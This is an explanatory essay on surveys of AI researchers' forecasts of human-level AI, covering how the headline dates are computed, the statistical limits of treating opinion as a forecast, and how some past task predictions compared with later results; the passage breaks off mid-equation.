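# AI researcher timeline surveys as a measure of opinion in the field

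## What the surveys ask and how one date is produced

AI researcher timeline surveys ask people who work in artificial intelligence when machines will equal or surpass humans across a broad range of work. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2009. The answers vary enormously from person to person, but the public mostly sees a single year. The best known is 2047, from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the longest-running series of its kind.

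### Who runs the ESPAI and who answers it

Katja Grace leads the survey and AI Impacts, the research project on the future of AI that runs it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, she explains that the team looks for the email addresses of everyone who has recently published at a set of leading AI research venues, and writes individually to each person whose address it finds. Until 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. Researchers qualify by having published a paper and don't have to show any skill at forecasting.

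The survey has had four waves. AI Impacts counts 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates that wave to December 2024, and AI Impacts posted the results in September 2026. The newest figures were therefore already 21 months old when they were posted, which is a long time in this field.

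AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical from wave to wave so that it can compare them. Before running the survey, the team had test respondents explain aloud what they took each question to mean as they answered. Most respondents see only part of the questionnaire. Software randomly assigns them topics and versions of questions, which lets the team ask more questions without making the survey longer for each person.

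### Two definitions of human-level AI

The 2023 wave has the fullest published account. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports it together with the 2022 results. The team asked about general human-level ability in two ways.

The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ..." Respondents are told to ignore tasks that require a human, such as serving on a jury. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question.

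Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people can, leaving aside any advantage that comes simply from being human. Before dating FAOL, the 774 people who answered this question estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become fully automatable. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to reach that point and gave a date for it too.

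Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so respondents are estimating when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them. If a laboratory could build a machine that did a surgeon's whole job better and at lower cost, surgery would count as automated under the survey's definition, even if hospitals, regulators and patients all refused the machine and every surgeon still had a job. A date for HLMI or FAOL is therefore not a prediction of mass unemployment, or of when anyone will notice a difference at work.

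Respondents answering the HLMI question must also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Someone who sees a real chance that a world war will halt research is supposed to set that chance aside, so they will give an earlier date than they would without this condition. The FAOL question has no such condition.

### From three pairs of numbers to one year

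Each respondent to the survey gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. The fixed-probabilities format specifies three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the respondent estimates how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach each. The fixed-years format specifies three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead, for HLMI), and the respondent estimates the chance that it will have arrived by each. The survey randomly assigns half the respondents to each format. Answers in the fixed-years format imply systematically later dates.

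The two kinds of answer are not directly comparable, so Grace and colleagues convert each person's three pairs into a curve that gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each future year. They use the gamma family, a standard set of distributions that start at zero on the day of the survey, rise, and then approach 100% with a long tail. Two parameters, shape and scale, determine each curve. For each respondent, a computer searches for the parameter values that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. Respondents give only the three points and never see the fitted curve.

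Next comes the averaging. Write F₁(t) for the first respondent's fitted probability that HLMI has arrived within t years, F₂(t) for the second's, and so on up to the Nth. The aggregate forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N.

For each year, the ordinary mean is taken of all respondents' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. The headline date is the year in which this average crosses 50%. In the 2023 wave, that year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The two events seem nearly the same as defined, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates are almost seventy years apart.

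Half the sample named a year for the 50% chance, but a mean of those answers would be useless because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer to the 50% question was 1,310 years for HLMI and about 784,000 years for FAOL. Averaging probabilities limits how much any single respondent can shift the result, because a probability must lie between 0% and 100%.

### Two things called "the median"

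A median is the middle value of the ordered answers. It handles extreme answers as well as an average of probabilities does, but it gives a different date. The table shows three invented respondents who all answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The first three columns of figures give their answers in years from the survey, and the last two give the probabilities on their fitted gamma curves.

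| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Curve at 21 years | Curve at 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 15 | 35 | 68% | 82% |
| Ben | 7 | 21 | 49 | 50% | 65% |
| Chloe | 50 | 150 | 350 | 2% | 4% |
| Mean of the three curves | | | | 40% | 50% |

The median answer to the 50% question is Ben's, 21 years. The average curve is only at 40% by then, because Chloe's probability is almost zero and Ana's is not high enough to offset it. The average reaches 50% at about 28 years. For a survey taken in 2023, the median therefore gives 2044 and the average curve gives about 2051. If Chloe had answered 1,500 years instead of 150 and lengthened her other answers in proportion, the median would not change and the average curve would reach 50% about a year later.

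In the real data, the average curve can reach 50% earlier or later than the median answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) includes the raw answers. Among the half of the 2023 sample who named years, the median answer to the 50% question was 20 years for HLMI (2043) and 70 years for FAOL (2093). Their average curve for HLMI crossed 50% after 17 years, sooner than the median. The published HLMI date, 2047, is later than both because it also includes the half who judged probabilities. A simple median leaves those people out because they have no answer to the 50% question.

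"The median" can correctly refer to either the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which is 2047, or the middle researcher's answer. Published accounts seldom distinguish the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the 2023 survey found "a median estimate" of a 50% probability by 2047, which most readers would take to be a typical respondent's view. Adamczewski, who knows the data well, also calls 2047 the median year. AI Impacts was more guarded when it announced an earlier wave in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which attributes its headline figure to "a complicated aggregate forecast." A common paraphrase, that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047, is wrong because it does not follow from the 2047 figure.

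### How far the analyst's choices move the date

Other analysts could reasonably use something other than gamma curves and ordinary means. Adamczewski rewrote the analysis of the 2023 data from scratch to find out how much the results depend on these choices.

Curve fitting can distort individual forecasts. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but not, in general, through three. When the fit is bad, it tends to match two of a respondent's answers and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years from the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turned real doubt into near-certainty. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the aggregate hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the bad ones matter so little.

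The method of combining the curves matters more, though it mostly affects the spread of the forecast. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities in each year. One can take the median instead, which for Ana, Ben and Chloe gives Ben's curve. In the survey data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, which makes the forecast more concentrated. The 50% year for each question stays close to the published one. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

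The ordinary mean also barely changes when a sceptic's estimate falls tenfold. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and the average of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would give about 3.2% and 1.0% respectively. Whether that is better depends on whether a researcher who writes 0.1% really means it. The method fails for the ESPAI anyway, because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the whole result.

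The headline year shifts most when the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions are pooled. Adamczewski pools them with equal weight, treating the two questions as different wordings of one. The resulting dates compare with those from the published method as follows.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
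| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the FAOL analysis gives 2110 where the journal paper has 2116, a small discrepancy compared with the others in the table.) The pooled 50% year is 26 years later than the usually quoted HLMI year, even though no respondent's answers have changed. Pooling is open to objection because it blends two sets of answers that disagree sharply for unknown reasons, but quoting HLMI alone is also a choice. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the FAOL date.

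A single year also obscures how much the respondents disagree. On the pooled figures, the middle half of researchers' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2048 range from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts is a confidence interval for the average, and it is narrow because the sample is large. Grace and colleagues point out that it narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, not because their predictions had converged. Adamczewski suggests quoting two points on the curve instead of a single year: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

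An analyst computes the date 2047 from answers that 1,714 people gave in October 2023. The answers concern what machines could do, not what people will use them for, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Every step of the calculation is public, and anyone can repeat it. The calculation alone cannot show whether the result is evidence about when such machines will exist or a record of what one group of people thought in one month.

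## A report of belief and a forecast of an event

The 2023 survey could be an accurate account of what AI researchers thought in October 2023 even if HLMI arrives in 2035, just as a well-run July poll can accurately show how people meant to vote in July, whoever wins in November. The survey's headline date of 2047 could also turn out to be right even if most respondents had typed in the first number that occurred to them. In that case, it would still have been wrong to quote the date as the considered view of the field.

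The year 2047 can therefore be read as a report of what a defined group believed at a given time, or as evidence of when the event will happen. The first reading is wrong if the group did not believe this, and the second is wrong if the event happens at another time.

### What would make each reading wrong

A report of what researchers believe can be shown to be wrong before anyone knows whether their forecast is right. According to the RAND Corporation's review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the survey's FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment." But respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. The review therefore attributes to them a belief about deployment that they never expressed, which would be an error even if machines did take over every job in 2116.

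Checking the survey answers as forecasts requires waiting, and it isn't obvious what event to wait for. HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task, including physical ones, which the blogger Zvi calls "a very high bar" in *AI Impacts Survey*. If machines failed to beat human workers at even one task, HLMI would not have arrived.

The forecast is also a set of probabilities. In the 2023 aggregate, HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so an arrival in 2035 would be no great surprise. The forecast would look bad only if HLMI arrived at a time that was very unlikely according to the curve. People normally come to trust a forecaster's probabilities over many forecasts, if about half of the events given a 50% chance happen, but HLMI can arrive only once.

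Election polls ask people how they would vote today. To predict the result, forecasters check how far polls at the same stage of earlier campaigns missed, then widen or shift their estimates accordingly. Timeline surveys cannot be adjusted this way, because there are no earlier arrivals of HLMI to show how far researchers tend to miss.

The comparison with election polls also makes the surveys look better than they are. An election poll measures the intentions of the voters who will decide the result. A timeline survey is more like a poll that asks voters who they think will win, because researchers' work affects when HLMI arrives, but their forecasts do not determine the date.

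The public tends to see the number presented as a forecast. VentureBeat's headline about the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. The story attributes the odds to the participants and includes their condition that science continues undisrupted, but the headline omits both.

### How the survey's authors describe their numbers

Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts "in AI research, not AI forecasting," and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's path. They advise readers not to treat the predictions as a "reliable guide to objective truth," but call them "one important piece of the puzzle."

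Others who work with such data use similar language. Adamczewski describes the headline curve as showing probabilities "in the aggregated opinion of respondents." *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 machine learning researchers, presents its results as highlighting "the beliefs of AI/ML researchers."

But Grace and colleagues still read the answers partly as a forecast. They call the averaged curve a forecast and list 2047 beside other people's forecasts, such as 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2031 from users of the forecasting site Metaculus (who had said 2039 in 2023). They also count AI researchers "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses." They therefore treat the answers as opinions that may also be weak evidence about the date.

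### Why a larger sample cannot correct a shared mistake

A simple equation separates what the survey measures well from what it may not measure at all:

estimate = true date + shared bias + sampling error

The true date is the year HLMI becomes feasible. The shared bias is the gap between that year and the answer the survey would give if every researcher in the field responded. Sampling error is the gap between that whole-field answer and the answer from the people who did respond.

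What the field believes is the true date plus the shared bias. A survey therefore measures the field's opinion accurately if the sampling error is small, but it forecasts the event accurately only if the shared bias is small too.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. Between 2022 and 2023 the sample grew from 738 people to 2,778, a factor of 3.76, so the sampling error fell by roughly half. Only some respondents saw the HLMI question, but the ratio is about the same if a similar share saw it in both years. A larger sample doesn't reduce a bias that respondents share. If researchers as a group underrate how long robotics will take, or how much money will flow into computing, surveying four times as many of them will only give a more precise estimate of the same mistaken view.

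The added precision can be misleading. Suppose that HLMI will arrive in 2035, that the average answer across the whole field would be 2050, and that individual answers typically differ from that average by about 40 years. The average from a survey of 738 people will then usually be within three years of 2050, and the average from a survey of 2,778 within a year and a half. Both surveys miss the true date by about 15 years, but the larger one's narrower confidence interval, still centered near 2050, excludes that date more firmly.

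The narrower band around the 2023 curve therefore reflects more certainty about average opinion, and is no sign that the opinion is right.

The equation leaves out non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. A larger sample doesn't remove that error either. It makes the survey a less accurate report of what the field believes, and therefore a less reliable forecast.

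### The argument against the forecast reading

The argument that survey dates are poor forecasts rests on four premises:

- Knowing a subject does not make someone good at predicting its future.
- Respondents disagree too widely for most of them to be right.
- Their answers change with the wording of the question.
- Nobody has an established method for making such predictions well.

If all of this is true, the shared bias could be large, and nobody could say what its size or direction is. Grace and colleagues accept all of these premises when they discuss their paper's limitations, so the dispute is about how much the premises prove.

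#### Expertise and forecasting skill

Grace and colleagues cite earlier research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly. AI researchers might do so too, because the date of HLMI depends on investment, chip supply and regulation as well as on algorithms, and researchers learn little about the first three from writing a good paper on computer vision. But they have also watched the technology develop, and someone who has seen promising methods succeed or fail for ten years has more evidence to base a forecast on than someone who has only read about them.

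A more recent panel allows a rough comparison of subject knowledge with forecasting skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), three groups estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median estimate was 2030 among AI experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions), and 2037 among members of the public.

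On this question, AI experts and superforecasters gave answers two years apart, and the public's answer was much later than either. That counts a little against the idea that researchers' lack of forecasting practice ruins their answers. It gives little support to the 2047 estimate, though, because both groups could be wrong, and superforecasters presumably read what AI experts write. The question was also about a specific benchmark a few years ahead, and HLMI is much further from anything either group has practice forecasting.

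#### Disagreement and the averaging of guesses

Wide disagreement limits how many respondents can be close to the truth. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes an expert panel's forecasts of how much of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered. The top quarter of the experts said 50% and the bottom quarter said 10%. The real share can't be close to both figures, so at least one of these groups will be far off.

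The same panel split over whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The top quarter put the chance at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%.

But disagreement alone doesn't show that a group's average is bad, because most members can be wrong while their average is right. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other contexts. For example, three people might say that an event is 10, 20 and 60 years away, while another three say 48, 50 and 52. If the event comes in 30 years, the first group's average is exactly right and the second group's is off by 20 years, though its members agree more closely.

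Averaging works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, provided that they make their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers, go to the same conferences and see the same products launch, so they will make some of the same mistakes, and averaging won't remove those.

Even a little overlap matters a great deal. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then N respondents are worth only

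N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Take an invented correlation of 0.1, which means that a tenth of the variation in people's errors comes from something they all share. The 738 respondents of 2022 would then be worth 9.9 independent guessers, and the 2,778 of 2023 would be worth 10.0. Nobody knows the real correlation, but for the average to deserve the trust that a sample of thousands suggests, it would have to be very close to zero.

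#### Wording

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, 2047 and 2116, gives a rough idea of how large the shared bias could be. If both questions are about the same event, there is only one true date, and sampling error is far too small to explain a difference of 69 years, so at least one answer must be off by 34 years or more. Grace and colleagues conclude from such effects that even aggregate answers to a particular question may not be an accurate guide. The 34-year figure holds only if the two events are the same, and they note that respondents may not think of them that way.

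Sensitivity to wording is less of a problem when comparing surveys from different years. In 2023, respondents asked for probabilities put HLMI 34 years away and those asked for years put it 17 years away, but both figures were lower than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Researchers' answers may therefore be informative about whether the date is getting closer, even if they are unreliable about the date itself.

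#### Methods and careful analysis

Unlike weather forecasters, people who forecast HLMI don't learn the next day whether they were right, and RAND lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Grace and colleagues recommend combining expert judgment with other noisy methods, including trend extrapolation, comparison with similar past events, economic models and prediction markets.

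Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he doesn't think most respondents are performing "a careful risk analysis." The survey does not ask them to back up their predictions, according to the article. Dietterich would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit properly. His criticism was mainly about the questions on the dangers of AI, but it also applies to the survey's forecast dates. Respondents supply three pairs of numbers and no reasons, and in 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

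Careful analysts also disagree. Grace and colleagues list the median dates from several explicit models. A model that estimates the necessary computing power from comparisons with biology gives 2052. One based on copying a human brain in software gives 2064. Two others give dates after 2100, and one based on research insights gives a date after 3000. These dates are even further apart than the survey's two headline figures. But the models' assumptions are stated, so a critic can find the weak one and dispute it, which nobody can do with an unexplained "20 years."

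Grace gives a more practical reply in the AI Impacts methodology FAQ, where she argues that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. She grants that good quantitative models would be better, but argues that where there are none, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often improve on the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide.

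This is a fair defense of consulting the surveys, but only a comparative one, since it would hold even if researchers were wrong by 30 years and ministers by 50. Grace doesn't claim more than that. She calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and says the best response to them is often urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact numbers.

The same FAQ answer gives a second defense, which treats the survey only as a measure of opinion and so doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate. Grace writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about it causing human extinction. If that were true, it could reassure the public. The survey shows that it is false, because many researchers put a non-negligible probability on that outcome, and it would show this even if all their probabilities were badly wrong.

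### When opinion is evidence of timing

An instrument with a large bias can still be informative. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high will still show which of two people is heavier. The four premises are good reasons to expect a bias of unknown size in the survey answers, so it is unwise to rely on 2047 as a date. But they don't establish whether the answers carry any information about timing.

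Opinion is evidence of timing only if researchers would answer differently in a world where the event is near and a world where it is far. The likelihood ratio measures how differently:

likelihood ratio = P(answer, if HLMI is near) / P(answer, if HLMI is far)

The top line is the probability that the survey would produce this answer in a world where HLMI is near, and the bottom line is the same probability for a world where it is far. Bayes' rule then says how much a reader should learn from the answer:

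odds after the survey = odds before the survey × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 25% chance that HLMI will arrive within 15 years ("near") and a 75% chance that it will take longer or never come ("far"), so the odds of near to far are 1 to 3. The reader then sees a survey in which the 50% date is less than 25 years away. The right conclusion depends on how researchers form their views.

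| How researchers form their views | Chance of this answer if HLMI is near | Chance of this answer if HLMI is far | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability of "near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow technical progress closely | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |
| They mostly follow the mood of the field | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 29% |
| Their answers have no link to the true date | 60% | 60% | 1 | 25% |

The same survey result doubles the reader's probability in one row and leaves it unchanged in another. If researchers follow progress closely, a distant date would have been informative too. An answer of more than 25 years would have had a 40% chance in the near world and an 80% chance in the far one, for a likelihood ratio of one half, and the reader's 25% would have dropped to 14%. Someone who would raise their probability after an early date but not lower it after a late one isn't treating the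 survey as evidence.

There is some reason to think the real ratio is above 1, because researchers see part of the relevant progress first-hand. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating that rate gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human level, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question. If HLMI were near, researchers would probably report faster progress or a shorter distance left to go, and so give earlier dates.

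But researchers' sense of progress may not be a good guide to whether progress is speeding up, because most of them reported a speed-up in all three surveys. In 2016, 67% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

The ratio must also depend on which dates one compares. A researcher in 2023 might well have noticed different things if HLMI was 5 years away than if it was 50 years away. It is hard to think of anything in a 2023 laboratory that would have differed depending on whether HLMI arrives in 2080 or 2110. The later part of the published curve therefore probably contains very little evidence about timing, even if the early part contains some.

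In its review, RAND makes the best case for taking the dates more seriously. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and RAND argues that this consistency across independent methods "strengthens the signal." If the methods are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the invented example, two sources with a ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 9 and raise the reader's probability from 25% to 75%. If the second source merely copies the first, the probability rises only to 50%.

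The methods are probably only partly independent. People who trade on prediction markets can read the surveys, survey respondents can read the models, and all of them see the same AI systems come out. RAND itself says that current forecasting "draws heavily on a narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives," which is hard to reconcile with calling the methods independent. Nobody can rerun the past decade with HLMI closer or further away to see how the answers would change. The nearest substitute is to compare the dates researchers gave for smaller milestones in earlier surveys with whether AI has since reached or missed them.

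## What happened when predicted milestones came due

The ESPAI also covers much narrower achievements than HLMI. In 2023, respondents predicted when AI would be able to do 39 separate tasks, from folding laundry to writing a machine learning paper. Some of those predictions can now be compared with what happened.

### The mathematics prediction

In 2023, AI Impacts added a task about long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Grace and colleagues report that an AI system is given a list of such problems and has to "solve one without more input from humans." AI Impacts makes only minor edits to its task descriptions between surveys, so the respondents of December 2024 should have seen much the same question. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

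AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Researchers had expected the first such result to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months. AI Impacts posted their forecast in the same month that the Navier–Stokes result refuted it. Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so the miss doesn't depend on one or two famous results.

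The 2054 date was a very bad forecast but probably quite an accurate report of opinion. It was about 28 years too late because of shared bias and sampling error combined. In 2023 each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 of the 2,778 people dated any one of them. The same fraction of the 1,580 people who answered in 2024 would be about 140. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 40 years (an invented figure, but a high one), the average of 140 answers will usually fall within three or four years of what the whole field would have said. Only a shared mistake can explain the remaining error of well over 20 years.

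The forecasts of other groups make it unlikely that the researchers who ignored the invitation knew better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the views of 339 experts on LEAP, a panel that answers questions every month. Its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037. The LEAP question was also easier, since it counted AI that gave human mathematicians substantial help. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

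In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes solution, the seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median prediction of December 2035. The question required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which would have made their forecasts somewhat later.

A few people expected it. A quarter of the LEAP experts thought the chance by 2030 was at least even. Todd also credits former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who in July 2025 predicted rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy." Todd gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027, and says the figure was low partly because of a belief that difficult problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than problems that need a new idea. Many mathematicians and AI researchers would have found that sensible at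 the time.

In December 2024, a journalist could have correctly reported that AI researchers thought such a result was decades away, but a mathematics department would have been mistaken to plan its hiring around that forecast.

### Tasks that came early and tasks that came late

The mathematics problem is the most dramatic case, but a single case could be a fluke, so the table adds three other tasks. "Even odds" is the year by which respondents collectively gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible.

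| Task | Survey | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model so that it scores better on a benchmark | 2023 | 2028 at the latest | By the end of 2025, possibly in 2024 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 at the latest | Probably by 2026 |
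| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Researchers still placed it in the future in October 2023 |

The evidence on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for some purpose, comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems. One of them is to fine-tune GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model. A score of 0 matches the code the AI system starts with, and 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, although the later figure covers only five of the seven problems. The ESPAI task requires any improvement on a chosen benchmark, a much lower standard than beating experts, so AI may have met it before 2025.

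The evidence for the payment website is less direct. According to Todd, by April 2026 AI models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Adding a standard payment service to an ordinary website is routine work, so AI models can probably do it by now.

These two forecasts were not bad. Respondents gave both tasks at least a 50% chance by 2028, and their even-odds dates could have been a year or two earlier, so the error is a few years at most. They did far worse on the tasks they thought hardest. In 2023 they gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least even odds within ten years. The other six were working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine learning paper, writing one, wiring a house, proving publishable theorems and solving a long-standing mathematics problem. AI did the last of these within three years. It has arguably done much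 of the theorem task too, though that task also requires the AI to routinely come up with the theorems.

Respondents in 2016 expected a robot to match a shop worker at doing laundry by about 2022. In 2023, a new set of respondents still placed this milestone in the future, reaching even odds at some point in the next ten years. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates. The predicted dates for three of the four occupations (truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon) had also moved later, while the date for AI researcher had moved earlier.

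It is harder to show that a forecast was too early than that it was too late. Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible once a top laboratory with ample money could have AI doing it within a year if it chose to. A successful demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, though it may have become so some months before. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that a task is infeasible, because perhaps no well-funded laboratory was interested in automating laundry. The best evidence that the 2016 date was too early is that researchers have since given a later one, and they could have been wrong both times.

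The method also makes some near dates too late. AI Impacts keeps old tasks in the survey even if it thinks AI has already done them, and the gamma curves start at zero on the day of the survey. A researcher who thinks a task was finished last year has no good way to express this. For example, writing a short Python program to sort a list still had a future date in October 2023, when ordinary chatbots could already do it. This can account for a year or two on an easy task, but not for 28 years in mathematics.

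Errors in both directions are harder to correct for than a constant error. If researchers' forecasts are decades too late for mathematics and several years too early for laundry, no single adjustment will correct both.

### How other forecasters did

Researchers' errors of decades look less damning when compared with other groups' forecasts. In October 2026, Todd scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were the main exception. They expected slightly too much, and things they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

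The experts in this comparison are LEAP panelists. They include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as computer scientists, so they are not a sample of the authors AI Impacts invites to its surveys. Their record is still the closest available check on how accurate informed opinion about AI was over the same period.

The biggest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a late 2025 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The exact percentages should be treated with caution because, as a reader pointed out under the post, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved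 five of them, while the experts had expected about two to be solved in 2026.

Todd, a panel member, forecast higher scores than most panelists on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected the 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. METR, which measures it, recorded that length in April.

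These misses are not fully independent. Todd traces many of the forecasts that were too slow to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. Anyone who got that question wrong would tend to miss on mathematics, coding and time horizons together, so ten misses with this one cause are closer to one piece of evidence about a group's judgment than to ten.

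Another group did well on some of the same material. The 421 people who took a public survey run by the website AI Digest forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were volunteers, mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
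| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were very close on FrontierMath and predicted too high a score on SWE-Bench Verified, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. However, they were predicting only about a year ahead and knew the recent scores. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, despite being unusually bullish about AI.

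The ranking that puts experts above superforecasters needs to be read with care. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that the two groups usually agree, and that when they differ, experts tend to predict more progress. That tendency will raise experts' scores when progress is fast and would lower them when it is slow, whether or not experts know more. The order also isn't fixed, since superforecasters gave the earlier date for eight-hour software tasks.

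The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists in an earlier tournament, held in 2022 on existential risk, were almost equally accurate on short-run questions in the specialists' own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap well within chance variation. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Neither superforecasters nor specialists beat simple algorithms.

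These results give modest support to using expert opinion in a forecast. Specialists know something the public doesn't, which suggests a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1. But when nearly every group predicts milestones too late, even the most accurate group can be off by years. A reader who relied on that group's median for LiveCodeBench Pro would have been badly misled.

### From single tasks to every task

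The error in the mathematics forecast doesn't by itself show that the HLMI date is also far too late, because applying the same error to HLMI gives absurd dates. Subtracting 28 years from 2047 gives 2019, four years before the forecast was made. Researchers overestimated the wait for the mathematics result about 17-fold, and dividing the 24-year wait for HLMI by 17 would put HLMI in early 2025.

The definition of HLMI explains part of the problem. Machines have to beat human workers at every task, so the date depends on whichever task takes longest:

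HLMI date = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

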